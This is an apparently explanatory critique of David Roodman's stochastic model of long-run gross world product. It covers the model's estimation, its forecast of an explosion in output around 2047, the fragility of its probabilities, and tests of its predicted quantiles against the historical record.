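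Roodman's search runs over ln a, b, ν and −1/B, which are closer to Feller's equation than the parameters of the GWP equation are. In the preferred fit they come out at −12.66, 0.0000186, −23.78 and −1.813. The remaining parameters follow from the definitions:

- σ = √(2a) / B
- δ = −b / B
- s = (a / B) · (1/B − ν)

Their standard errors come from the delta method, which works out how much each derived number moves when the directly estimated ones move slightly.

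### A trial on simulated histories

To test whether this method recovers B better than Kremer's does, Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B, since nobody knows the true B of real history. Each began at $1.6 billion and followed the GWP equation in steps of a tenth of a year, using the preferred fit's parameters, including a B of 0.552. It ran until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. Roodman then kept only 36 values from each history, with the same relative spacing as the real series. For example, if a simulated economy reached $100 trillion in half the time that the real series covers, its last figures were five years apart instead of ten.

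Both methods were then given the same 36 values.

| | Maximum likelihood | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Found an estimate | 97.1% of histories | 98.8% of histories |
| Spread of the estimates of B (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.136 |
| Average error in B | −0.0008 | +0.019 |

Maximum likelihood has almost no bias, and its estimates vary much less. About 95% of them should fall between 0.45 and 0.65, compared with roughly 0.30 to 0.84 for least squares. Their standard deviation of 0.05 matches the standard error that Roodman reports for B in the real data, so his standard error is about right if the model is correct.

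The paper is inconsistent about the number of histories. The text gives 10,000, but a footnote describes keeping 1,000 out of 1,222, after discarding those that ended lower than they began. The larger number is more likely, because Roodman reports that chance alone would produce an average error of 0.0008 or more about 13% of the time. That is close to what 10,000 histories would give, while 1,000 would give around 60%.

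Roodman says that theory guarantees this result. In large samples, maximum likelihood is the most precise method available when the data come from the model being fitted. The trial therefore shows that the formulas and the computer code work with only 36 data points. It cannot show that history follows the equation, and the simulated figures had no measurement error.

On real data, the choice of method and sample seems to matter far more than the trial suggests. Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56 for world population since 10,000 BCE, about half of Kremer's 1.03. The bias of least squares in the trial was only 0.019, so it explains little of this gap. Roodman's sample also starts later than Kremer's and includes nearly three more decades of falling birth rates.

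### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Each version either includes or omits the three oldest estimates, and uses figures for either every year or every tenth year after 1950. Standard errors are in brackets, and Y is in billions of dollars.

| Sample | Steps | B | s (× 10^(−4)) | δ (× 10^(−5)) | σ (× 10^(−3)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 1.49 (0.28) | −3.95 (1.15) | 3.27 (0.44) |
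| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 0.73 (0.22) | −1.03 (0.60) | 4.08 (0.66) |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 3.62 (1.20) | −38.6 (19.8) | 4.19 (0.84) |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 1.47 (0.58) | −3.37 (12.7) | 4.57 (0.92) |

In all four samples, B is more than ten standard errors above zero and at least about nine below 1, the value in the 1960 population paper. But the estimates differ by up to 0.2, or about four standard errors, so the choice of sample adds more uncertainty than the standard errors show. An economy ten times as large grows 2.7 times as fast under the lowest estimate and 4.3 times as fast under the highest. The median explosion year ranges from 2041 to 2073 across the samples.

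The values of s are hard to compare because s is the growth rate at an output of $1 billion, and B determines how that rate rises with output. At the 2019 level of output, the four fits imply expected growth of 4.9%, 8.5%, 4.4% and 7.1% a year, in the order of the table. Actual growth that year was 2.9%. For 10,000 BCE, the preferred fit implies growth of 0.016% a year, or one doubling in about 4,400 years.

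At the preferred estimate, depreciation is so slow that the world's productive power would take about 20,000 years to halve if nobody renewed it. Machines and skills wear out far sooner, so Roodman suggests that ideas are the stock that matters in the long run. The standard error is almost four times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no depreciation at all. If the estimate is taken at face value, an economy tends to shrink when its output is below $69 million a year, which is what about 170,000 people would produce at subsistence.

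Using ten-yearly figures instead of annual ones raises B by 0.11 or 0.12. Roodman attributes this to the recessions and recoveries in the annual data, and the noise term probably contributes too. In the preferred fit, annual growth at the 2019 level of output has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but actual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% every year from 1951 to 2019, which is strong evidence against high volatility. B controls how both growth and volatility rise with output, so a fit to annual data can reduce volatility in rich economies by lowering B. Consistent with this, the third sample's standard deviation is only 4.6 points. If this is what happens, the annual data lower B partly for a reason unrelated to whether growth accelerates.

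Errors in the early figures could also distort B, and Roodman tested this by shifting the whole series. Multiplying each estimate by e^(−h) cuts the estimate for 10,000 BCE by 63% and leaves recent ones nearly unchanged. Growth in the distant past then looks faster, and B falls from 0.552 to 0.492. Multiplying by e^h instead raises B to 0.616. When both series end in 2000, switching to De Long's lowers B from 0.595 to 0.517. None of these changes undermines the conclusion that B is positive.

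However, they all change the early history smoothly, and an error at a single date can matter more. In Roodman's series, growth roughly doubled, from an average of 0.039% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 0.083% between 1 CE and 1500. If output in 1 CE was 75% higher, the top of HYDE's range, the two rates become 0.045% and 0.046%, and the acceleration before 1500 nearly disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who generally defends continuous acceleration, made a similar point in a comment on Garfinkel's essay and accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE may be too noisy to support any conclusion about growth rates.

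Random errors do not generally create an appearance of acceleration. As Kremer points out, if an estimate is too low, growth over the following interval looks too fast, so low levels appear to go with high growth. This makes a positive B harder to detect. A more serious danger is that the compilers may have filled gaps in the data with a theory of growth in mind. Kremer judged that McEvedy and Jones's theory, if they had one, was that population surges after a great invention such as farming and then levels off, which is not the pattern the equation describes.

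### The test against exponential growth

The test for exponential growth compares the full model with a restricted version in which s is zero. The restricted model cannot fit better than the full one, which includes s = 0 as a special case, so the test measures how much worse it fits. If growth had been exponential, twice the difference between the two totals would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. That figure is 61.7 in the preferred sample and between 39.5 and 62.9 in the other three. Roodman reports p-values of 0.000 for all four. For the preferred sample, the full model makes the weighted history about 25 trillion times as probable as the restricted one does.

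Constant growth is easy to reject, since output in the series grew by 0.005% a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and by 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019, about 750 times as fast. Almost any model in which growth was slow in antiquity and fast in modern times would also fit the series much better than the exponential model.

One such account, Hanson's (1998) *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes world output over two million years as a combination of three exponential phases, roughly hunting, farming and industry. A simplified example has two sectors, an old one with an output of 1,000 that grows by 0.1% a year and a new one with an output of 1 that grows by 1%. At first the total grows by barely more than 0.1% a year. The new sector catches up after about 770 years, when total growth has reached 0.55%, and after 1,500 years the total grows by almost exactly 1%.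 For most of that time, the growth rate rises with output, much as in Roodman's equation. Then it stops rising, and output never reaches infinity.

Garfinkel argues that a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Christiano disagrees. A model with three exponential phases needs a starting size and a growth rate for each, so it has six parameters before any allowance for noise, while Roodman's equation has four including noise. The extra parameters should make the three-phase model fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also thinks that three steady phases fit the data since 1500 very badly, because growth kept accelerating within what should have been a single phase, and expects that Roodman's model would fit better in a direct comparison if both models allowed for noise and measurement error.

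That comparison would be a much harder test than the one against s = 0. The figures since 1500 are the most reliable and support Christiano's side, at least until the mid-twentieth century. The earlier figures can't settle whether growth was already accelerating before industrialization, because a plausible error in the estimate for 1 CE is enough to remove most of the acceleration they show.

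## When the fitted model says output becomes infinite

Each set of fitted parameters implies a distribution of dates on which output could become infinite. Simulating thousands of rollouts would approximate this distribution, but Feller's solution gives it exactly. Roodman derives the formula in an appendix.

### From the density to a date

The density behind the likelihood was a sum of products of gamma densities, Σ g(λ; m − ν + 1) · g(x; m + 1). It covers only the paths on which output is still finite. Adding it up over all positive values of x therefore gives the share of rollouts that have not exploded yet. Each g(x; m + 1) is a complete probability distribution and adds up to 1, which leaves

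Σ g(λ; m − ν + 1) = F(λ; −ν)

F(λ; −ν) is the cumulative gamma distribution, meaning the probability that a random number G, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape −ν, is below λ. (The equality comes from integrating by parts over and over.) All other rollouts have reached infinity, so

share exploded by time t = 1 − F(X0 / (a · t̃); −ν)

where X0 is the starting value of X and t̃ is again the time on the slowing clock.

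A rollout is thus still finite at time t with the same probability that G is below X0/(a · t̃), which is the probability that X0/(a · G) is above t̃. The explosion time on the slowing clock therefore has the same distribution as X0/(a · G). Converting back to calendar time gives

t = −ln(1 − b · X0 / (a · G)) / b

and when b is close to zero this is simply

t = X0 / (a · G)

A single random number, G, determines the date, and a smaller G means a later explosion. If the shape is a whole number n, G behaves like the wait in years for the nth random event, when events happen once a year on average. G's average equals its shape, and its standard deviation is the square root of the shape. A larger shape therefore gives a narrower range of dates relative to the time until the explosion.

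In the example economy with σ at 0.05, X0/a is 800 and the shape is 7. The median draw from that distribution is 6.67, so the median wait is 800/6.67, or 120 years, as given earlier. With depreciation of 0.5% a year, b is 0.005 and b · X0/a is 4. If G is below 4, the formula for t requires the logarithm of a negative number, and the rollout never explodes. About 11% of draws are that low.

### The preferred fit from 2019

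The same steps work for the real economy. In the preferred fit, ln a is −12.66, −1/B is −1.813 and ν is −23.78, and GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion:

- a = e^(−12.66) = 0.00000318
- X0 = 73,640^(−1/1.813) = 0.00207
- X0/a = 651

The median of a gamma distribution with shape 23.78 is 23.45, so the median time until output becomes infinite is 651/23.45, or 27.8 years. Counting from mid-2019, the median date falls in 2047. Depreciation delays it by less than three days because the period is so short.

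| Share of rollouts that have exploded | G | Years after mid-2019 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6 | 17.8 | 2037 |
| 5% | 32.3 | 20.1 | 2039 |
| 25% | 26.9 | 24.2 | 2043 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 27.8 | 2047 |
| 75% | 20.3 | 32.0 | 2051 |
| 95% | 16.4 | 39.8 | 2059 |
| 99% | 13.9 | 46.8 | 2066 |

In nine out of ten rollouts, output becomes infinite between 2039 and 2059. A rollout reaches 2100 with finite output only if G is below about 8, a third of its average, which has a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

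Without noise or depreciation, output would become infinite in 2045 under the same parameters. Noise delays the average date to 2048 because of the extra term from Itô's rule.

The next three doublings of output make up much of the wait. On average the first takes 9 years, the second 6 and the third 4, and the infinitely many after that take another 9 years in total. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the forecast depends on growth speeding up enough for the next one to take about half as long.

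### What the ±16 years measures

In the plain-language companion to the paper, Roodman gives the median explosion year as 2047, with a 95% confidence range of ±16 years. This range describes uncertainty about the median, so it does not mean there is a 95% chance that output explodes between 2031 and 2063. The range comes from a standard error of 8.1 years, which reflects how well 35 observations determine the parameters. If the parameters were known exactly, the range would shrink to zero, but the dates in the table would still be spread over decades because the future would still be random.

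That spread has a standard deviation of 6.1 years, so imprecision in the parameter estimates adds slightly more uncertainty than the random shocks, such as wars, plagues and inventions, that the noise term represents between now and the explosion. The two sources are roughly independent, and together they give a standard deviation of about 10 years. Roodman's charts of simulated futures include both, because each of the 10,000 rollouts uses slightly different parameters drawn from the range consistent with the fit.

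Including both affects the extremes most. If the median wait of 27.8 years is uncertain by about 30%, as its standard error implies, the chance of no explosion by 2100 rises from 1 in 200,000 to roughly 1 in 500.

Neither figure allows for the equation being wrong. Roodman notes this about the simulated spread in a footnote to the companion piece, and it applies equally to the ±16 years. A simple calculation suggests how much it could matter. In the equation without noise or depreciation, the time left is

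t_c = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit implies expected growth of 7.1% a year, which gives the 2045 date. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. If growth accelerated from there with the same B, the explosion would come in 2082. This 37-year difference is more than twice the quoted ±16, and comes from changing one assumption, that the level of output alone determines expected growth. A model in which growth eventually levels off would have no explosion date.

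### One chance in 10^69

The paper puts the chance that output never explodes, starting from 2019, at 8.36 × 10^(−70), which the companion piece rounds to 1 in 10^69. This is the probability that G is below b · X0/a, the condition for a simulated path never to explode. In the preferred fit, b is 0.0000186 and X0/a is 651, so the threshold is 0.012.

The average G is nearly 24, so a value below 0.012 is extremely unlikely. It would be like seeing 24 of the random events described above, which happen once a year on average, within the first four and a half days. In the model, the economy would need a run of bad luck long enough to reduce output to $69 million a year, about a millionth of its 2019 level, where depreciation of 0.003% a year could exceed reinvestment.

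The exact figure has almost no meaning, even if the equation is right. For small thresholds the probability rises with roughly the 24th power of b, so doubling b makes it about 14 million times as large. And the data barely determine b, whose standard error is nearly four times the estimate. Holding the other parameters fixed:

| Value of b | Chance that output never explodes |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative | 0 |
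| 0.0000186 (the estimate) | 10^(−69) |
| One standard error higher | 10^(−53) |
| Two standard errors higher | 10^(−47) |

If b is zero, the world's productive power does not depreciate, and if b is negative, it grows by itself. In both cases every rollout eventually explodes. Roodman's standard error for the probability that a rollout never explodes is nearly fifty times the probability itself, so we cannot tell from the data whether that probability is tiny or zero.

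All of these values are so close to zero that the differences have no practical importance. They are all low because, in the model, an economy as large as today's is far above the level at which depreciation could stop its growth. For even 1% of rollouts to escape, with the other parameters unchanged, productive power would have to depreciate by about 3.9% a year, over a thousand times the estimated rate.

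The larger mistake would be to treat 10^(−69) as a degree of confidence about the world. Output cannot become infinite, so the real probability that it never does is 1, but the model puts it near zero. No amount of extra GWP data would fix this unless the equation also changed.

Doubt about the equation also dominates when the number is applied to a weaker claim, such as that growth will become extremely fast. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance that growth will never accelerate again, for reasons the model leaves out. That alone makes the probability of a future without very fast growth about 10^63 times the model's probability of escape.

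Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, considered such a weaker claim in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He asked whether explosive growth, defined as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, would happen by 2100. In the preferred fit this is nearly the same event as infinite output, because once expected growth reaches 30%, the median remaining wait is less than seven years. But Davidson weighed the long acceleration against some 150 years of steady growth in the leading economies, and concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. His conclusion falls short of the model's near-certainty because he allowed for doubt about the equation, which the model's own probabilities leave out.

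### How far the date moves

The choice of data changes the median year by up to three decades. The first four rows below are the four samples from the previous section. The last two come from the test that shifted the whole series down or up by its margins of uncertainty.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) | Chance of never exploding, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 | 9 | 5 × 10^(−139) |
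| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 0.630 | 2041 | 7 | 7 × 10^(−44) |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.429 | 2073 | 14 | 4 × 10^(−154) |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 | 8 × 10^(−70) |
| Preferred, early output lower | 0.492 | 2050 | | |
| Preferred, early output higher | 0.616 | 2043 | | |

Large errors in the ancient figures turn out to matter little if they all run in the same direction. The downward shift delays the explosion by only three years. Recent figures mostly determine the growth rate from which the extrapolation starts, and the shift leaves them almost untouched. (Roodman also tried De Long's series, which moves the median from 2031 to 2022, but both of those fits stop in 2000.)

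Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 matters much more. It delays the median by 19 years if the data start in 1 million BCE and by 26 years if they start in 10,000 BCE. Most observations in the annual samples come from after 1950, when growth was fairly steady, and these samples give both a lower B and slower expected growth at the 2019 level of output. In the samples that start in 10,000 BCE, switching to annual figures lowers expected growth from 7.1% to 4.4% and B from 0.552 to 0.429, so the formula for the time left, 1/(B × growth rate), gives about 53 years instead of 26.

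The range within each fit does not reflect this disagreement. With the parameters held fixed, the annual fit from 10,000 BCE puts 90% of explosions between 2065 and 2083, while the preferred ten-yearly fit puts 90% between 2039 and 2059, so the two ranges do not overlap. The standard errors partly bridge the gap, since a 95% range for the annual fit's median runs from 2045 to 2101 and just includes the preferred fit's 2047. Roodman describes the preference for the ten-yearly fit as mild, so it would be fairer to give the model's date as the 2040s to the 2070s than as 2047.

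The chance of never exploding, in the last column, varies far more, by a factor of about 10^110. It is smallest for the annual fit from 10,000 BCE, even though that fit has the latest median date and the fastest depreciation of the four, both of which would seem to make never exploding more likely. The reason is that this fit has the least noise relative to its drift, with a shape of 94 instead of 24, which makes very bad luck much rarer. The chance of never exploding therefore mainly measures how much randomness the fit allows, and is a poor guide to how soon an explosion is likely.

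### The forecast from 10,000 BCE

The same formula also gives a forecast from the start of the series, when output was $1.6 billion. X0 is then 0.77 and X0/a is about 243,000, roughly 370 times its 2019 value. The distribution of G is unchanged. Under the preferred parameters, the median explosion year from this starting point is 1527, with a standard error of 3,263 years.

| | From 10,000 BCE | From 2019 |
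|---|---|---|
| X0/a | 243,000 | 651 |
| Median explosion year | 1527 | 2047 |
| Standard error of the median | 3,263 years | 8 years |
| 90% of rollouts explode between | 1900 BCE and 7400 CE | 2039 and 2059 |
| Chance of never exploding | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 8 × 10^(−70) |

The later forecast's range of dates is hundreds of times narrower only because the expected wait is shorter, not because the model has become better at forecasting. In both forecasts, the longest wait among those 90% of rollouts is about twice the shortest. That factor of two covers most of recorded history when the wait is thousands of years, and two decades when the wait is 28 years. If the world economy is further from an explosion than the equation implies, the range for this century is too narrow as well as too early.

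Depreciation is no longer negligible over such long periods. Without it, the median explosion from 10,000 BCE would come more than 1,100 years earlier, in the fourth century CE. It also makes escape easier, because G now only has to be below 4.5. That still has a probability of just 1.6 × 10^(−10), or about 1 in 6 billion. (The companion piece gives 1 in 100 million.)

The median explosion year of 1527 is consistent with output still being finite. About 43% of rollouts from 10,000 BCE have not exploded by 2019, so it is unremarkable that actual history hasn't either. Roodman sees the agreement between forecasts from the two ends of the series as evidence for the fit, but this is modest support because the model was fitted to all of the data in between.

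The other samples do worse on this test. With annual data after 1950, the median explosion year for rollouts from 10,000 BCE is 3620, with a standard error of over 8,000 years, and 15% of rollouts never explode. In that fit, economies smaller than $1.16 billion tend to shrink, and the series starts not far above that level, at $1.6 billion.

The two fits that start in 1 million BCE give still lower odds of an explosion. In the annual one, output starts at $50 million and the threshold is $77 million, so the economy initially tends to shrink, and the chance that it never explodes is 98%. When Roodman simulated 99 rollouts, one exploded within 250,000 years and the other 98 decayed. With ten-yearly data, the threshold is slightly below $50 million and the chance of never exploding is 61%. Under both fits' parameters, the economy needed great luck to reach its 2019 size, but an explosion from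 there is practically certain.

Roodman offers two explanations for why the model makes humanity's rise look improbable. The first is that the model is roughly right and the rise was improbable. Only in a history with a takeoff would anyone be around to calculate the odds, so we should not be surprised to find ourselves in one. This is a version of the anthropic principle from physics. The second is that the model is badly incomplete, which Roodman says it surely is. In a poor farming society, a fall in population leaves more land for each survivor, so incomes rise and the population recovers. A single-variable equation cannot represent this, so small economies in the model are too unstable. It may also be unrealistic to expect the same parameters to hold before and after the development of language.

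The second explanation is more plausible, because the first relies on an exceptional coincidence to defend a model that has known faults in exactly this part of history.

### Population and output per person

Roodman also fitted the equation to three related series, using data that start in 10,000 BCE and have one figure per decade after 1950. France represents the most advanced economies because its records are unusually long and its economy has generally ranked near the top in both Roman and modern times.

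| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Standard error (years) | Median explosion year, from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 | 8 | 1527 |
| World population | 0.558 (0.068) | 2175 | 48 | 1831 |
| World output per person | 1.699 (0.335) | 2028 | 5 | 6822 BCE |
| French output per person | 0.945 (0.262) | 2065 | 43 | 6674 BCE |

These dates cannot all be right. GWP is population multiplied by output per person, so if output per person became infinite in 2028, GWP would become infinite then too, not 19 years later. The method does not require separate fits to agree, and the conflict shows how much a date can depend on which quantity one extrapolates.

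The population fit has almost the same B as the GWP fit, but its median date is 128 years later, again because of the starting growth rate. Under this fit, expected population growth in 2019 is 1.2% a year, close to the actual 1.1%, which puts infinite population about 1/(0.558 × 0.012) ≈ 150 years away. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in birth rates. But the equation can represent that fall only as negative random shocks to a process that still accelerates, so even this fit predicts that population growth will rise again from now on, contrary to United Nations projections.

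The model's economic interpretation also fits population less well than output. Its main term represents output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. If the equation described population instead, people would be the only input to producing more people, and food, medicine and technology would have no separate role.

Output per person is harder still to interpret because it is a ratio, which a society cannot reinvest the way it can invest part of its total output in machines or research. Economists often work with per-person figures when they treat population growth as determined outside the model. That assumption is unreasonable over twelve thousand years, because for most of that time population grew in response to output.

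The shape of these two series also causes problems. World output per person rose only from $400 to $712 between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and then to $9,663 by 2019. To fit a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb, the equation needs a very high B of 1.7, which implies that an economy with ten times the output per person grows about 50 times as fast. The fitted model then overestimates recent growth, with an expected rate of 7.6% in 2019 against an actual 1.8%. It also fits the early data poorly. Starting from $400 in 10,000 BCE, the median rollout explodes after little more than 3,000 years, a period in which actual output per person hardly changed.

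The French series has only 21 observations, and the two oldest, for 10,000 and 5000 BCE, are world figures that Roodman copied. The evidence against exponential growth is much weaker than for the other series, with a p-value of 0.016. The French series also has so much noise relative to its drift that the predicted explosion date means little. Even with the parameters held fixed, 90% of rollouts explode between 2042 and 2135.

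## How the noise term accounts for past accelerations and slowdowns

The GWP equation has no term for farming, the steam engine or the Black Death. The same drift function applies in 4000 BCE and in 1900 CE, so the noise term has to account for any century in which growth was faster or slower than the drift implies. In the fitted model, the industrial revolution is a series of positive random shocks, as a few generations of good harvests would be.

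The noise term also represents ignorance about how the economy works. Roodman points out that population, technology and capital may interact deterministically but in ways too complicated to work out, and that a simple random equation can capture some of that behaviour.

### Alternative histories

Because a shock to output also changes all later growth, early shocks have the largest effect. Under the preferred parameters, a shock that adds 10% to output in 10,000 BCE makes the median explosion date about 650 years earlier, while the same shock in 2019 makes it about 17 months earlier. Both shocks raise the growth rate by about a twentieth, but the ancient economy has thousands of years of slow growth ahead in which the gain can build up.

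The companion article by Roodman plots 20 rollouts from 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Such an early explosion is rare. With the parameters held at the preferred estimates, fewer than 1% of rollouts explode by 3000 BCE, while about 14% are still finite in 5000 CE. Roodman thinks of the dips as "statistical Black Deaths", but such labels are only illustrations, because the equation models only output and not the causes of its changes, such as inventions or mild weather.

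### Two thousand years of luck, counted in years

The transformed variable X, which reaches zero when output becomes infinite, gives a simple way to measure the cumulative effect of the noise term on actual history. In the preferred fit, X falls by an average of 0.0000723 a year whatever the size of the economy, apart from a small effect of depreciation. Any fall in X can therefore be converted into the number of years it would take at the average rate. Between 1870 and 1913, for example, X fell from 0.0207 to 0.0126, which would have taken 112 years at the average rate rather than 43.

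| Period | Years elapsed | Years of average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 999 | 261 |
| 1000–1700 | 700 | 476 |
| 1700–1820 | 120 | 148 |
| 1820–1870 | 50 | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 43 | 112 |
| 1913–1950 | 37 | 53 |
| 1950–1980 | 30 | 63 |
| 1980–2019 | 39 | 30 |

The world economy advanced faster than the model's average speed in every period from 1700 to 1980, even the one that contains both world wars and the Depression. It made about 450 years' worth of average progress in those 280 years. In the model, this good luck is needed partly to make up for earlier bad luck. From 1 CE to 1700, the economy made only about 740 years' worth of progress in 1,700 years, and depreciation explains only about 30 of the roughly 960 missing years.

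When the model forecasts from 1 CE, the median rollout explodes around 1226, and only about 1 in 200 rollouts has output in 1700 as low as the actual figure. Errors in the data may explain much of this discrepancy. If the estimate for 1 CE is too high, which is possible given its margin of 75%, growth over the following centuries was faster than it looks. But if the data are taken at face value, the long stagnation before 1700 is at least as hard for the model to explain as the industrial revolution.

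### Three intervals in detail

Measuring a shock in standard deviations shows how large it is compared with what the noise term normally produces. If Y is output at the start of an interval, expected growth is roughly s · Y^B, and the noise in a single year has a standard deviation of roughly σ · Y^(B/2). Good and bad years partly cancel, so the standard deviation of average growth over T years is smaller by a factor of √T.

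In 1700, output was $397 billion, which gives expected growth of 0.40% a year and yearly noise of 2.4 percentage points. Over the 120 years to 1820, the noise in the average shrinks to 2.4/√120, or 0.22 points. Actual growth averaged 0.52% a year, which is 0.12 points above expectation, or about half a standard deviation.

| Interval | Expected growth per year | Noise in the average | Actual growth per year | Gap in standard deviations | Predicted quantile |
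|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.22 points | 0.52% | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 0.48 points | 2.1% | +2.8 | 99% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.1 points | 3.5% | −0.8 | 22% |

The last column uses Feller's exact formula to calculate the predicted quantile, which is the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual outcome. The exact formula allows growth and noise to rise during the interval, so 1870–1913 is a little less extreme than in the rough calculation. That period still has the highest quantile in the series. The next highest, about 98%, is for 4000 to 3000 BCE, when the estimated population doubled from 7 million to 14 million.

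By contrast, growth in the early industrial revolution looks ordinary under the fitted model. Growth from 1700 to 1820 was faster than in any earlier interval since 1500, but the model's parameters were also fitted to later data, and they already imply rapid growth for an economy of that size.

In the third row, growth of 3.5% is well below the expected 6.0%, but the shortfall is minor relative to the size of the model's noise.

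### Too much noise from year to year

The preferred fit implies 10 percentage points of yearly noise for 2019, but the standard deviation of actual growth since 1950 is only 1.4 points. The preferred parameters imply so much noise that world output would have fallen in about 22 of the 69 years from 1951 to 2019. In the actual series, output fell only in 2009.

The noise should also have grown with the economy, from 4.9 points in 1950 to 7.0 in 1980 and 10 in 2019. The standard deviation of actual growth was 1.3 points both from 1951 to 1980 and from 1991 to 2019, although output was several times higher in the later period. The postwar record therefore does not support the form of the noise term.

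The preferred fit does not use the yearly figures after 1950, so yearly noise is estimated from intervals of a decade or more, on the assumption that shocks in different years are independent. From 1870 to 1913, growth exceeded expectation by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year. Independent shocks mostly cancel over 43 years, so an average deviation of that size would be typical only if the standard deviation in each year were 1.4 × √43, or about 9 points. If growth was instead high for a lasting reason, such as the spread of railways and factories, the same record is compatible with very little yearly noise.

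The spread of explosion dates in the fitted model comes from decades of large, independent yearly shocks, but the uncertainty in the actual record seems to be mostly about which slow-moving trend the world is on. This is a reason to distrust the forecast's range of dates as well as its central date.

### Testing the predicted quantiles

If the model is right, the 35 predicted quantiles should be spread roughly evenly between 0% and 100%, and each should be unrelated to the one before. Roodman tests both properties.

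The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of readings at or below some level and the share expected if they were spread evenly. In the preferred fit, 20 of the 35 readings (57%) are no higher than 43%. An even spread would put only 43% of them there, so the gap is about 14 percentage points. Random draws from an even distribution produce a gap at least this large about half the time (Roodman reports a p-value of 0.489). He adds that the fit may pass only because the sample is small.

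The second test looks for serial correlation, a tendency for high readings to follow high ones and low readings to follow low ones. Here the preferred fit fails, with a p-value of 0.007. The most recent readings show why:

| Interval ending in | Predicted quantile |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 65% |
| 1870 | 74% |
| 1913 | 99% |
| 1940 | 87% |
| 1950 | 28% |
| 1960 | 96% |
| 1970 | 92% |
| 1980 | 67% |
| 1990 | 43% |
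| 2000 | 34% |
| 2010 | 34% |
| 2019 | 22% |

Roodman notes that growth rose steadily relative to the model's expectations through 1913 and fell steadily from 1960. Growth in the postwar boom was well above expectation, but no later decade did better relative to the model than the decade before it, because growth did not accelerate as output rose.

An even longer run occurs much earlier, with all eight readings from 200 to 1000 CE below one third. If the draws were independent, this would happen about once in 6,500 tries. The compilers of the atlas probably drew smooth curves through centuries for which they had little evidence, which may explain part of the run. Errors from such smoothing would create serial correlation even if actual growth had none.

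The other fits do no better on this test:

| Data | Evenness (p-value) | No serial correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.489 | 0.007 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| World population | 0.795 | 0.000 |
| World output per person | 0.019 | 0.050 |
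| French output per person | 0.426 | 0.047 |

With annual data, the GWP fits fail both tests, partly because their noise is too large. In the annual fit from 10,000 BCE, yearly noise is over 4 percentage points in the 2010s, while actual growth from 2011 to 2018 stayed between 3.4% and 4.3%. Growth in all eight years therefore falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fit's predicted distribution, where a correct model would put only one or two of them.

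### Forecasts from earlier data only

All these readings come from parameters that Roodman estimated with the full series, so data from a surprising century influenced the model used to test it. He therefore ran a stricter test that fitted the model only to earlier data. For 1820, he used data up to 1700, simulated 10,000 paths from 1700 to 1820 with slightly different parameters for each, and checked where actual output fell among them. He did this for each of the 14 observations from 1600 to 2019. Before 1600, there were too few data points to fit the model reliably.

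When the model is fitted only to earlier data, output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its predictions, compared with the 65th when the fit includes later data. A model fitted to the world before 1700 does little to predict the growth that followed. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though each of those fits includes the growth that came just before. In 14 independent draws, there is only about a 1% chance of getting three results that high in a row. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

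The paper describes the readings since 1960 as low, and the companion article singles out the four from 1990 to 2019. In this version of the test, the models behind these later forecasts are fit to data that include the industrial revolution but not the decades of steadier growth that followed, so they imply more acceleration than occurred.

The model does not predict the industrial revolution from earlier data, and once the data include it, the model wrongly predicts that the acceleration will continue. It fits the whole series well because its single set of parameters is a compromise between these two errors.

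### Between the 40th and 60th percentiles

Roodman also reports a much more favourable result from a different comparison, in which all the simulated paths start in 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, where the percentiles for each later date reflect how far the paths have spread by then.

With the parameters held fixed, the rollouts have spread widely by 2019. Their 40th percentile is about $2 trillion, roughly actual world output in 1900, and their 60th percentile is infinite because 57% of them have already exploded. World output in 2019 could have been a thirtieth of what it was, or a thousand times as large, and still have fallen between these percentiles. Roodman's own simulations also vary the parameters, which adds to the spread.

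The observations inside the band also do not count as separate successes. Output in 1100 CE cannot be far from output in 1000 CE, so a path that is near the middle at one date is likely to be near the middle at the next. Roodman also chose the parameters to make this particular history as probable as possible, and parameters that put it far from the middle for most of twelve thousand years would have fit poorly.

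Forecasting each observation from the previous one removes most of this advantage. Only 4 of the 35 readings then lie between 40% and 60%, when about 7 should. The result from 10,000 BCE shows that the model can produce histories with roughly the right shape, but is only weak evidence of how well it predicts the next decade or century.

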